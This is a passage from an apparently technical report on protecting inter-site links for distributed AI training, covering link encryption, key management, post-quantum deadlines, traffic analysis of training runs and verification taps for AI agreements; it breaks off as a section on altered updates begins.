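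Masking also has drawbacks. Each masked number needs enough bits to hold the sum across all sites, so eight sites that compress their updates to 4 bits per number would have to send 7 bits, or 75% more data. If a site fails after the others have applied their masks, the masks no longer cancel, and the remaining sites need another round of messages to repair the sum. Masking also fits badly with Decoupled DiLoCo, whose syncer can proceed when just one learner is ready. The sum is then that learner's update, so masking doesn't hide it.

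Secure aggregation makes the most sense when the participants don't trust each other. A single developer's sites can normally see each other's updates and only need to keep outsiders from reading them. Encrypting the whole message is a simpler way to do that, and it also hides the sum.

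## Encrypting long-haul links at full speed

Encrypting whole messages hides weights and gradients from anyone who taps the fiber. Developers usually do this with a *link encryptor*, a device at a site's boundary that encrypts all traffic entering the inter-site link. A matching device at the far end decrypts it. The usual method is AES-GCM, which combines the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher the US government adopted in 2001, with a check for tampering. The mathematics is well understood, and most of the difficulty on a training link is in supplying keys and trusting the equipment that uses them.

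### How AES-GCM protects a packet

Network equipment splits a 680-gigabyte gradient into about 450 million packets of 1,500 bytes each. To encrypt a packet, the sender needs a 256-bit secret key shared with the receiver and a *nonce*, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. The nonce isn't secret and usually contains a packet counter.

The encryptor divides the packet into blocks of 16 bytes and numbers them. For each block, it runs the nonce and the block's number through AES, which produces 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. These bytes form the *keystream*. The encryptor then combines data and keystream with the operation ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

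ciphertext = data ⊕ keystream

If the data is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver generates the same keystream and recovers the data, since 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. A 1,500-byte packet has 94 blocks, and no block depends on another, so a chip can work on many of them at once, which makes the method suitable for fast links.

Encryption alone does not stop tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the decrypted data flips too, so the attacker could damage a gradient without being able to read it. AES-GCM therefore adds an *authentication tag*, a 16-byte code computed from the ciphertext and any unencrypted headers.

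The calculation resembles this one with small numbers. Suppose both ends know a secret number, 5, and a mask for this packet, 30. The ciphertext blocks are 7 and 12, and the tag is the remainder after division by 101:

7 × 5² + 12 × 5 + 30 = 265, so the tag is 63

If an attacker changes the 12 to 13, the correct tag becomes 68. The attacker doesn't know the secret number, so they can't tell that the tag has to rise by 5. The receiver finds a mismatch and discards the packet.

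With real authentication tags, a forged 1,500-byte packet has less than a 1 in 10³⁶ chance of passing. An attacker who replaced every packet on an 800 Gbps link with a forgery for a year would have less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of getting one through. The receiver also checks the packet counter, so it can reject a genuine packet that an attacker recorded and sent again.

An eavesdropper without the key can see only the size, timing and direction of the traffic, though these still reveal something about the run. An attacker who tampers with the link can delay or destroy packets but can't make the far site accept forged or altered ones. The authentication tag shows only that the sender had the key, so it doesn't protect against a compromised site that sends harmful updates.

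All of this fails if the sender repeats a nonce. Suppose it encrypts a second message, 0010, with the keystream it has already used, 0110. The ciphertext is 0100. A listener who combines the two ciphertexts, 1101 ⊕ 0100 = 1001, gets the same result as combining the two messages, 1011 ⊕ 0010, because the keystream cancels out. If the listener knows part of one packet, such as a standard header, they can read the same part of the other. A repeated nonce can also reveal the secret number used to compute the tags, which lets an attacker forge packets.

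### Where the plaintext reappears

Equipment can apply AES-GCM at several points between the accelerator and the fiber. Encrypting closer to the accelerator means fewer machines handle *plaintext*, the unencrypted data. The table's last column gives the bytes each method typically adds to a packet.

| Layer | Encrypts between | Readable on the link | Plaintext reappears in | Added bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
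| Optical transport | optical terminals | optical framing | the terminals and the site network | usually none |
| Ethernet (MACsec) | neighboring switches or routers | Ethernet addresses | each of those switches or routers | 24–32 |
| IP (IPsec) | gateways | the gateways' IP addresses | the gateways and the site network | 54–57 |
| Network card (PSP) | network cards | the machines' IP addresses | the cards and the machines' memory | about 40 |
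| Accelerator | accelerators | addresses needed for delivery | the accelerators only | varies |

Optical encryption covers everything inside a wavelength, including packet addresses and the boundaries between packets. A developer that leases dark fiber can run the encryption equipment itself. On a lit service, the carrier may own the terminal and hold the keys, so the encryption may not prevent the carrier from reading the traffic.

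*MACsec* is a standard for encrypting Ethernet frames over one hop between two devices. On dark fiber, that hop can run from one site to the other. If the hop ends at a carrier's router, that router decrypts the frames, which exposes the plaintext to the carrier. *IPsec* encrypts each packet and wraps it in a new one with a readable address, so routers along the way can forward it without decrypting it. IPsec is therefore the better choice for a lit service.

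All three methods leave traffic unencrypted inside the site. An intruder who controls the router that applies MACsec could copy the traffic before encryption or turn the encryption off. The traffic-copying functions that Salt Typhoon used in carriers' routers would be just as useful to an intruder in a developer's routers.

Encrypting on the network card keeps plaintext out of the site's switches too. Google developed PSP (PSP Security Protocol) for this purpose and published it in 2022. The receiving card can calculate each connection's key from a master key, so it doesn't have to store millions of keys. Broadcom (2026) lists PSP among the security options for AI networks, along with MACsec and a newer method from the Ultra Ethernet standard that uses keys shared by a group of machines.

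The best protection would encrypt data in one accelerator and decrypt it only in another, so that the host computers never hold it unencrypted. Commercial equipment does part of this. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts all traffic among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. But data bound for another site leaves the rack through a network card and needs separate encryption.

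The earlier Blackwell generation has other limits. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out that its memory isolation depends on a protected area of the CPU, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip. Encryption between accelerators also rules out some shortcuts, such as having a switch add up gradients in transit, because the switch would need the plaintext.

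Pluggable transceivers with built-in encryption receive the plaintext and hold the key, so the developer has to trust their manufacturer.

### How fast the equipment is

Encryption no longer limits the speed of a single connection. The fastest documented optical encryptor is Ciena's *WaveLogic 6 Extreme 2 x 1.6T 8 x QSFP-DD/QSFP-DD800 Encryption Module*, which encrypts 1.6 Tbps on each of two wavelengths with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys. A full chassis handles 12.8 Tbps. Ciena's earlier products reached 200, 400 and then 800 Gbps, according to its *1.6T quantum-safe encryption*.

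Router makers have built MACsec into equipment designed to connect AI data centers. Cisco (2025) introduced the 8223, a 51.2 Tbps router that encrypts without slowing traffic, and Cisco (2026) identifies the method as MACsec. The router's 800 Gbps ports can reach up to 1,000 km with suitable optics, according to CRN Asia's *Cisco unveils industry's first 51.2T router to power distributed AI networks*. Computer Weekly reports that Broadcom's Jericho4 chip also applies MACsec on every port at full speed and can combine four 800 Gbps connections into one of 3.2 Tbps.

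Marvell (2026) announced the COLORZ 1600, the first pluggable transceiver that combines 1.6 Tbps with MACsec. According to BriefGlance's *Marvell Unveils 1.6T ZR/ZR+ Pluggable and 2nm Coherent DSPs*, samples of the company's new products were due to reach customers in the second half of 2026, so the products may not be ready for a working training link yet.

The largest links would still need a lot of this equipment. One of Meta's fiber pairs, at 51.2 Tbps, would fill four Ciena chassis at each end. Meta's upper figure for traffic between two regions, 48 Pbps, would fill 3,750 chassis at each end. A Cisco router with half its ports facing the site and half facing the link could encrypt 25.6 Tbps toward the other site, so the same fiber pair would need two routers at each end.

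Encryption also uses some capacity. MACsec adds 32 bytes to each packet, or about 2% of a 1,500-byte packet. On a 48 Pbps link full of packets that size, the added bytes take up about 1 Pbps, the capacity of some 20 fiber pairs. Packets of 9,000 bytes reduce the loss to about 0.35%. IPsec uses more capacity because it adds a second set of addresses, but its loss also falls below 1% with the larger packets.

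Encryption delay matters less on long routes because it is small next to the fiber's own delay. Ciena's *1.6Tbps Quantum-Safe Communications* advertises encryption "without added latency", which can't be literally true because every calculation takes some time. But a 1,500-byte packet takes only 15 nanoseconds to arrive at 800 Gbps, so waiting for the whole packet before checking its tag adds almost no delay.

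Under the pessimistic assumption that each encryptor takes 10 microseconds and each site has two in a row, a round trip passes through eight encryptors and takes 80 microseconds longer. On NVIDIA's link between Chicago and Ashburn, which had a round trip of 21 milliseconds, that adds 0.4%, about the same as making the route 8 km longer. On WhiteFiber's 83 km link, the same encryptors would add 9%, so a developer with sites close together has more reason to measure the encryptors' delay before buying them.

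### When the packet counter runs out

Fast links use up nonces quickly. The original version of MACsec numbers packets with a 32-bit counter, which has about 4.3 billion values. At 800 Gbps, each 1,500-byte packet takes up 1,538 bytes of the line, including Ethernet headers and the gap before the next frame. That makes about 65 million packets per second:

4.3 billion ÷ 65 million per second ≈ 66 seconds

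After 66 seconds, the sender has to switch to a new key or stop sending, because continuing with the old key would repeat nonces and expose the data.

At 1.6 Tbps, the 32-bit counter lasts 33 seconds. It lasts longer with larger packets, reaching six and a half minutes with 9,000-byte packets at 800 Gbps. Small packets use it up faster. Cisco's 8223 can process more than 20 billion packets a second across its 64 ports, according to Converge Digest. At that rate, an average of over 300 million packets a second per port, the counter would last less than 14 seconds.

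MACsec allows frequent key changes because a receiver can briefly hold both the old key and the new one, so packets already in the fiber aren't lost. But the devices then need a new key about once a minute. If the software that supplies keys crashes, the link has to stop soon afterward.

A better solution is the extended version of MACsec, whose 64-bit counter would last about 9,000 years at 65 million packets per second. Each packet contains only the lower 32 bits, and both ends keep track of the rest, so the longer counter takes up no extra capacity. A buyer should check that the equipment at both ends supports this version.

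Even with a long counter, an operator can't keep the same key forever. AES never produces the same keystream block twice under one key, whereas random blocks would occasionally repeat. Someone who records enough traffic could in theory use this difference to learn something about the data. After 18 hours at 800 Gbps, the chance of telling the keystream from random data is only about one in four billion, so changing keys every few hours leaves a wide margin. A device that restarts also needs a new key if it might have lost its counter value.

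### How two sites agree on a key

The simplest method is a *pre-shared key*. Trusted staff install the same secret number in the encryptors at both sites, and one device uses it to encrypt fresh session keys before sending them to the other. MACsec often works this way. The method needs no public-key cryptography, but anyone who later steals the installed key can decrypt the session keys in recorded traffic and use them to decrypt the rest of the recording.

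*Key exchange* avoids that weakness by creating a new shared secret over the open link. In a small version of the Diffie–Hellman method, both sites use the number 2 and keep only remainders after division by 29. Site A picks a secret 5, calculates 2⁵ = 32, and sends the remainder, 3. Site B picks a secret 8, calculates 2⁸ = 256, and sends the remainder, 24. Site A then calculates 24⁵ and site B calculates 3⁸, and both get the remainder 7 as their shared secret, while a listener sees only the 3 and the 24.

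With large enough numbers, no ordinary computer can work out the secrets from the messages. Both sites delete their secrets afterward, so an attacker who breaks in later can't use them to decrypt old recordings. The sites also need to prove their identities to each other, usually with digital signatures. Otherwise, an attacker between them could set up a separate key with each site and read everything.

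### Recording now and decrypting later

A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, including its modern elliptic-curve form, and RSA, an older public-key method. An attacker who records the key exchange and the encrypted traffic today could later use one to recover the session keys and read the traffic.

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, signed on 22 June 2026, identifies the collection of encrypted traffic for later decryption as a present risk. Low-communication training makes this attack more practical because an attacker has far less traffic to store for years.

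How much this matters depends on how long the contents stay valuable. Diplomatic messages can be sensitive for decades, but a model trained in 2026 will probably be far behind the best ones by the 2030s. Old weights might still help someone misuse the model, and traffic from reinforcement learning could reveal methods that have stayed secret. Expert estimates of when a suitable quantum computer will exist differ widely.

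The attack leaves AES largely intact. The NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists AES with 256-bit keys as resistant to quantum computers, but says RSA and elliptic curves need replacing at any key size. The suite (CNSA 2.0) replaces them with ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA-87 for signatures.

With ML-KEM, one site sends a public key, and the other uses it to wrap a random secret that only the first can unwrap. The security rests on the difficulty of solving systems of equations with small random errors, for which no fast method is known on ordinary or quantum computers. The public key is 1,568 bytes, far larger than the elliptic-curve keys it replaces. The size hardly matters on an 800 Gbps link that changes keys every few hours, but the key is too big for the unencrypted opening messages of IPsec's key exchange. The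 NSA therefore expects IPsec devices to do a smaller key exchange with an older method first, and then run ML-KEM inside the encrypted connection.

In the table, *national security systems* are mainly military, intelligence and classified government systems. The last date is a proposal from NIST, the US standards institute, and comes from a timeline by Stern (2026).

| Deadline | Requirement | Applies to |
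|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | new purchases comply with CNSA 2.0 | national security systems |
| End of 2030 | no equipment that can't support CNSA 2.0 | national security systems |
| End of 2030 | post-quantum key agreement | other high-value or high-impact federal systems |
| End of 2031 | post-quantum signatures | other high-value or high-impact federal systems |
| End of 2031 | CNSA 2.0 mandatory | national security systems |
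| 2035 | no quantum-vulnerable public-key methods | NIST standards |

The NSA allows exceptions to its deadlines, but the White House's order lists none for the systems it covers. The order sensibly puts key agreement before signatures, because a future quantum computer can decrypt traffic recorded today but can't impersonate a site in a key exchange that has already finished.

These deadlines don't apply to a private training run just because the model is valuable. But the order tells federal procurement officials to propose a rule by 19 December 2026 that would require certain contractors to meet NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The rule could cover an AI developer that sells to the government, depending on how the final version defines those contractors.

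Equipment makers advertise post-quantum key exchange. Ciena's 1.6 Tbps module supports NIST's methods, and Cisco describes the 8223's algorithms as "post-quantum resilient". A developer should ask which algorithms a device uses and what each is used for, since AES-256 alone could justify such a label even if the key exchange remains vulnerable to quantum attack.

Some engineers prefer a *hybrid*, which combines an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA doesn't require this for security. It argues that hybrids add complexity, and that security products fail more often because of software or configuration errors than because of broken mathematics. It also considers pre-shared keys, used according to established standards, a better stopgap than post-quantum software that hasn't passed official validation. Pre-shared keys are a realistic option for a developer with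 a handful of sites and its own trusted couriers.

#### Old RSA keys

RSA keys of 1,024 bits were once common, but they are now too short to be safe against an attacker with enough computing power, even without a quantum computer. AES, modern elliptic curves and RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more are still safe against such an attacker.

Old management systems, device certificates and firmware signatures may still use 1,024-bit RSA keys. If such a key encrypted session keys, an attacker who breaks it can read recorded traffic from those sessions. If it only signed a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the recorded traffic stays secret, but the attacker can impersonate a device that still uses the key. A forged firmware signature could be worse, because it might let the attacker install software that leaks every new key.

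#### Why the NSA rejects quantum key distribution

*Quantum key distribution* (QKD) sends a key as very faint light, in quantum states that an eavesdropper can't measure without disturbing them. Ciena's encryptor can accept keys from a QKD system. But the NSA tells owners of national security systems not to use QKD without consulting the agency. It considers QKD impractical for these systems because the technology addresses only some threats and would require major changes to communications equipment.

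QKD only supplies keys, so the sites still need AES to encrypt the data and another method to prove who they are. It is also poorly suited to long training routes. Ordinary amplifiers destroy the quantum states, and commercial systems typically reach only about 100 km. A 2,000 km route would need about 20 relay stations in remote buildings, each holding the key in unencrypted form. An eavesdropper can also stop the supply of keys by disturbing the light. ML-KEM has none of these problems and runs over the existing fiber.

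### Two encryptors in series

A flaw in one encryptor can expose everything that passes through it. For classified traffic on commercial equipment, the NSA's approach is to encrypt twice. The sending site's inner device encrypts the data, and the outer device encrypts the result with a separate key. An attacker who breaks into the outer device finds only ciphertext from the inner one. The current version, 1.3.0, of the multi-site package in the NSA's *Capability Packages* allows each layer to use either IPsec or MACsec.

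The benefit depends on how independent the devices are. Suppose each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both devices have one is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If there is also a 0.5% chance that both devices share a vulnerable chip or piece of software, that risk alone is more than ten times larger. Buying from two suppliers reduces this risk but may not eliminate it, because rival brands sometimes use the same components.

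The NSA originally required the two encryption layers to come from different manufacturers. Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* notes that the agency now accepts one manufacturer for both layers if the company can prove that the code and the cryptographic implementations are sufficiently independent. This requirement addresses the cause of shared flaws more directly, but it is harder for a customer to judge that evidence than to check that the layers come from two companies.

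Thiergart and colleagues apply the stricter form of the rule to AI in a draft standard that the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The draft is for Security Level 5 (SL5), the research organization RAND's term for security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. It requires at least two encryptors from different manufacturers, in series, at every connection between facilities. This requirement covers general traffic, since the draft bars direct network links between the enclaves that hold the weights.

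Each encryptor must also meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 adds protection against someone who opens the device to extract its keys, which matters for equipment in a building that contractors visit. A certificate covers only particular versions of a product. Ciena's (2024) security policy for its older WaveLogic 5 Extreme encryption modem, for example, covers three hardware versions and one firmware version. A developer may therefore have to wait for the fastest new equipment to be validated, or delay a software update that the certificate doesn't cover.

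Government agencies and their contractors can also get *Type 1* encryptors, which the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues suggest these may be preferable where the government cooperates. They leave open whether FIPS Level 3 is enough against the attackers they have in mind, and are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several validated encryptors in a row.

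Their doubt is reasonable, although it probably has little to do with AES. An attacker with years to prepare could tamper with both devices before delivery, recruit an administrator, or steal the plaintext before it reaches the inner encryptor. Separate administrators for the two devices would make this harder. Supplying keys differently for each layer, such as pre-shared keys for one and ML-KEM for the other, would also help, because a single theft or mathematical breakthrough would then not open both.

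### When an encryptor fails

A secure encryptor *fails closed*, which means that it blocks all traffic when something goes wrong. The alternative is to let traffic through unencrypted, and then an attacker could get the weights by making the encryptor crash. But with two encryptors at each site, four devices have to work at the same time. If each works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works

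0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6%

of the time, which leaves about 35 hours of outages a year. For a run in which every site waits for the others, those hours idle all the accelerators.

A second, parallel chain would reduce expected downtime to about eight minutes a year if the two chains never failed for the same reason. But they may well fail together, because a faulty software update, an expired certificate or a broken key server could stop both at once. The spare chain also needs its own keys, because two devices that encrypt with the same key and start counting from the same number would repeat nonces. On a link that needs hundreds or thousands of encryptors, a second set is expensive.

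Thiergart and colleagues list several unsolved questions, including how to provide backup for encryptors that fail closed. One partial solution is to divide a large link into many small ones, each with its own encryptor, and spread the traffic over those that still work. The run then slows down when a device fails instead of stopping. Low-communication training also helps, since its sites need fewer encryptors and can keep computing for a while without a connection.

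### What the cloud companies say they encrypt

The four largest American cloud and data center companies can all encrypt traffic between sites, but they describe their practices in varying detail. Microsoft says it applies MACsec to Azure customers' traffic whenever it travels between data centers outside boundaries Microsoft controls. Amazon says it encrypts all data on its global network at the physical layer before the data leaves its secured facilities. Google says it encrypts and authenticates data at one or more layers when the data leaves physical boundaries Google controls, and it also uses PSP in its own network.

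Meta has said less about this. Its open-source switch software, FBOSS, includes code for MACsec, but that doesn't show which links Meta encrypts.

Outsiders know much less about the links built for AI. Microsoft's general promise should cover OpenAI's training traffic if Microsoft treats OpenAI as an ordinary Azure customer on the Fairwater network, but Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this. CRN Asia reports that a Microsoft executive endorsed the chip family in Cisco's new router, but the endorsement is not evidence that Microsoft uses the router's encryption between Wisconsin and Atlanta. None of the four companies has publicly said, for any named training link, where the traffic is decrypted, who controls the keys, whether the key exchange is post-quantum, or whether there is a second encryptor behind the first.

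## What an observer learns from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of synchronization traffic, but an observer can often still see when the sites exchange data, how much they send and in which direction. *Traffic analysis* means drawing conclusions from this information. On a training link, it can reveal that a run exists, how fast it is going and roughly how big the model is, but not the model's weights.

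### Why training traffic is regular

Every training step runs the same operations on a batch of about the same size, so steps take about the same time. *Metronome* (2025) divides a step into a computation phase and a synchronization phase with heavy traffic. In ordinary data parallelism, every gradient is also the same size, whatever text is in the batch. A run with five-second steps therefore sends a burst of the same size every five seconds for weeks.

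Network engineers like the regularity of training traffic because they can plan around it, but it also benefits an eavesdropper. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) describes the traffic as highly predictable and estimates that a single exchange can last for seconds. In an interview for *Revolutionizing Datacenter Networks via Reconfigurable Topologies* (2025), Manya Ghobadi of MIT called the traffic of a months-long run "beautifully predictable and periodic".

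### Estimating the size of the model

The size of a gradient is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per number, according to Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*. An observer can turn this around:

weights ≈ burst volume ÷ bytes per number

Suppose two sites send each other 700 gigabytes in every burst. About 3% of that is packet headers and encryption overhead, which leaves 680 gigabytes. At two bytes per number, the model has 340 billion weights. But the observer has to guess the number format, and the same burst would mean 170 billion weights at four bytes per number or 1.36 trillion at four bits.

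Avesani and colleagues also distinguish the size of the gradient from the amount of traffic that crosses the network, which depends on how the machines exchange the gradient. The table shows how far an observer's estimate could be from a model's true size of 340 billion weights if the observer always assumes two sites, plain data parallelism and two bytes per number.

| Arrangement | Sent per burst or step | Observer's estimate |
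|---|---|---|
| Two sites, full gradient | 680 GB | 340 billion |
| Weights sharded across two sites | 1,020 GB | 510 billion |
| Eight sites passing sums around a ring | 1,190 GB | 595 billion |
| Two sites, 4 bits per number | 170 GB | 85 billion |
| The same, in 24 equal fragments | 7 GB | 3.5 billion |

In the sharded case, each site sends its half of the weights twice per step, once for the prediction and once for the error calculation, and then sends half of the gradient. The last two rows use techniques from *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which reports that using four bits per number caused no loss of performance. If the fragments differ enough in size, a patient observer could correct for them by counting the bursts before the pattern repeats.

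The same method also sends data while the accelerators are computing, which flattens the bursts and makes it harder to tell where one exchange ends and the next begins. Lost packets can also make an observer overestimate the volume, because the sender transmits them again. In a simulation by Scazzariello and colleagues, a collision with local traffic at the destination made the sender retransmit about 90% of a 250-megabyte transfer, so an observer on the link would have counted nearly twice the real volume.

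The formula does not apply to pipeline parallelism, because the sites exchange intermediate results instead of updates. Llama 3 405B would send about 520 gigabytes per step this way with its largest batches, which an observer could mistake for the gradient of a model with 260 billion weights.

### Experiments with encrypted traffic

Researchers at George Mason University and their collaborators have tried to use a device's traffic to identify the type of model it is training. All three experiments used federated learning and compared *convolutional* networks (CNNs), which mostly process images, with *recurrent* networks (RNNs), which process sequences one item at a time. The last also included *Transformers*, the design behind today's language models. The F1 score in the table combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

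| Experiment | Observer's position | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* | on the one computer that ran everything | CNN, RNN | 95.65–100% accuracy |
| FLARE | at the Wi-Fi access point | CNN, RNN | F1 of 0.98–0.99 |
| FLINT | within radio range of a 5G cell | CNN, RNN, Transformer | F1 of 0.93 |

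Shuvo and Hossain tested their classifiers on 23 recordings, so an accuracy of 95.65% means one mistake. They warn that the small dataset probably led the classifiers to learn the peculiarities of these recordings.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setup, with a laptop, a MacBook and a small NVIDIA computer on Wi-Fi. The observer recorded the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets for about five minutes at a time. When the test included kinds of models the classifier had not seen, the F1 score fell to between 0.88 and 0.91. The traffic separated CNNs from RNNs much better than it separated one CNN from another. The CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences, so the classifier may partly have recognized the task rather than the architecture.

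An observer of a 5G network can't see individual packets, so *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) instead decoded the unencrypted messages in which a base station tells each device when to transmit and how much. A classifier using volume and simple timing statistics reached an F1 score of 0.834. Adding the rhythm of the training rounds and filling in messages that the receiver had missed raised the score to 0.930. But the classifier usually failed to flag unfamiliar workloads as unknown, and assigned 88.9% of them to one of the three families it was trained to recognize.

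These results show that encrypted traffic still has a usable pattern, but they are little guide to what a spy would learn from a frontier run. In the experiments, the observer could follow each device separately, and the updates were tiny. One FLINT test padded them to 5 or 10 megabytes, tens of thousands of times smaller than a 680-gigabyte gradient. Nearly every leading language model is a Transformer, so the observer of a frontier run would already know the model family. The number of layers or the training method would interest a spy more, but none of the three experiments tested whether these can be recovered from a link between data centers.

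### What the network's operator can reconstruct

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) got much further with large language models because its observer ran the network. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud built it to find slow training jobs on a platform whose customers don't reveal how their jobs are set up. It uses *flow records*, which list the source, destination, size and time of each transfer but not its contents.

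The software first groups GPUs that communicate with each other. It then uses the operator's map of the hardware to merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it correctly found 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs.

Next, the software works out how each job divides its work. Pairs of GPUs in a pipeline keep sending transfers of one size, while pairs that exchange gradients send a mixture of sizes at the end of a step. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, this rule classified 96% of the pairs correctly from one minute of records. Accuracy rose to 100% when the software also applied the rule that if A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group. The software then uses the gradient exchanges to mark the end of each step. The resulting timeline differed from the job's logs by no more than 0.3%.

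Encrypting only the contents would not stop this analysis, because the addresses would still be readable. But someone who taps the fiber between two sites has far less information than Jiang and colleagues had. A link encryptor that uses MACsec or IPsec hides the addresses of individual machines, so all their transfers appear as one stream. The eavesdropper also has no map of the hardware and cannot see traffic that stays inside a site.

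Separating the traffic of different jobs is a serious problem even for an operator. *SAKURAONE* (2026), an account of a GPU cluster, notes that the byte counters on its switches couldn't separate traffic by job, so the measurements for one job included a second job on the same switches. The cluster's readings were taken every 60 seconds, which also smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. An eavesdropper needs finer timing than that, and preferably a link that carries only one run.

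Dedicated training links often meet that second condition. If the network spreads the traffic evenly over 120 fiber pairs, a tap on one pair shows the run's full timing pattern but only a 120th of its traffic volume. The observer could measure the step time from that tap, but would need to know the number of pairs to estimate the model's size.

If only the network cards encrypt the traffic, the machines' addresses remain readable on the link between sites. An observer could count the machines taking part at each site and see which ones exchange data. A second layer of encryption at each site's boundary would hide the addresses.

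### What stays secret

The table lists what an observer could plausibly infer from a dedicated link with encrypted contents and no other disguise.

| Inference | Clue | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| A run is under way | regular bursts for days or weeks | other scheduled transfers |
| Step time | interval between bursts | sites that exchange only every *H* steps |
| A pause or failure | missing bursts | maintenance on the link |
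| A site has rejoined | one large transfer in one direction | an ordinary backup |
| Approximate model size | volume per burst | compression, sharding, number format |
| Reinforcement learning | large copies one way, much smaller replies | copies of a finished model |

When a site rejoins the run, an observer can check an estimate of the model's size against the size of the checkpoint the site receives. With AdamW, the checkpoint is about three times as large as the weights. Counting traffic bursts gives the number of training steps but not the amount of training text, because the size of a gradient doesn't depend on the size of the batch.

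A rival could use the encrypted traffic to judge how large a run is and when it ends, which may hint at a coming release. Someone who wants to disrupt the run would learn when an interruption would do the most damage.

The weights and the training text remain secret as long as the encryption holds. Two different gradients of the same model have the same length, and encryption makes both look random. Gradient inversion needs the unencrypted gradient values, so it doesn't work on this traffic.

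Chatbot traffic leaks more than training traffic because chatbots send an answer piece by piece, and the size of each encrypted packet depends on the words in it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. During reinforcement learning, an observer could similarly estimate the length of each answer if a remote site sends each one separately as soon as it is finished. Sending answers in large batches of fixed size would prevent this.

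### Hiding the pattern

*Padding* adds meaningless data so that messages of different sizes look the same. Shuvo and colleagues tested this in the FLINT experiment by compressing updates where possible and padding them to a fixed size. The attack still identified 79.8% of the samples, although the defense increased traffic by 14 to 89%. Padding to 5 megabytes stopped the attack completely for CNNs, but padding to 10 megabytes left 85.2% of them identifiable, and neither size protected RNNs at all. The timing of the rounds was still visible, so a defense has to hide timing as well as size.

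*Constant-rate transmission* hides the size and timing of the real packets. The sender transmits packets of equal size at equal intervals and fills them with dummy data when it has nothing to send. IPsec has long included a basic form of this, *traffic flow confidentiality*, which allows extra padding and dummy packets. IP-TFS, a 2023 internet standard, wastes less capacity because it can combine several small packets into one fixed-size packet or split a large packet across several.

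Sending dummy data to keep traffic at a constant rate takes more extra bandwidth when the real traffic is uneven. Suppose the sites exchange 680 gigabytes in the first second of each five-second step, which requires 5.4 Tbps. Sending at this rate all the time would move 3,400 gigabytes per step, five times the useful amount. If the training software can spread the exchange over the whole step, a constant 1.1 Tbps is enough and needs almost no dummy data. Low-communication training reduces the volume of dummy data further. A run that needs a steady 0.84 Gbps could be hidden in a constant 1 Gbps stream, which adds 0.16 Gbps, or about a fifth.

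Encryption at the optical layer can hide traffic patterns without extra packets. Optical transport equipment sends frames at a fixed rate whether or not they contain data. If the encryptor also encrypts the empty space, an eavesdropper sees the same steady stream either way. This costs little for a developer with its own fiber, because the equipment keeps each wavelength lit anyway. Constant-rate transmission can be expensive on capacity that the developer shares or pays for by volume.

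The stream also has to continue through failures and after the run is over, or an observer will be able to tell when the run failed or finished. The dummy data should therefore come from the encryptor, which keeps working when the training machines crash. Even then, an outsider can see the link's capacity and may learn about the run from the site's electricity use.

### Using the same pattern for verification

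Researchers who study AI agreements want to use this regularity to check what a data center is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whether a power meter outside the chips could reveal a training run that its operator is trying to hide, but it tests its methods on synthetic data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses recordings of 17 AI models and finds that a single training update can be visible even when the hardware answers users' questions before and after it. The recordings include attempts to disguise training by slowing it down or mixing in other work.

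*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of classifying activity from traffic within servers as medium. It notes that training and ordinary use both divide work among chips, so their traffic patterns may be too similar to tell apart. It rates the feasibility of classifying activity by the number of chips as low, because an operator could split one large job into many that look harmless.

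Other proposals would give an inspector more than timing and volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving accelerators. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya describes a tap that records the time and a *hash* of each message, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. The operator keeps the original messages. An inspector can later demand the message behind a hash and check, inside a secure cluster, whether it fits the work the operator declared. The operator can put a splitter on the tap's output to check that the tap sends out nothing else.

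nacicankaya estimates that equipment to inspect traffic between a data center and the outside world would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 GPUs, about 0.01% of what the site cost to build. That equipment could handle 60 Tbps, a hundred times the estimated traffic from answering users. A training link can carry far more. Equipment for 48 Pbps, the top of Meta's range, would cost about $700 million, so inspectors would probably have to sample the traffic.

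Constant-rate transmission would also hide the real traffic volume from an inspector who measures it outside the encryptor. A tap could instead hash messages on the site's side of the encryptor, where the data is readable, or the operator could hand over old keys later. The tap would be another device that handles unencrypted weights and gradients. The operator can't hand over keys that exist only inside protected hardware that never releases them.

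## Altered updates and a compromised site

An attacker who wants to damage a model instead of copying it has to change what the sites send each other. On an encrypted link, authentication tags and packet counters prevent this unless the attacker has the key.

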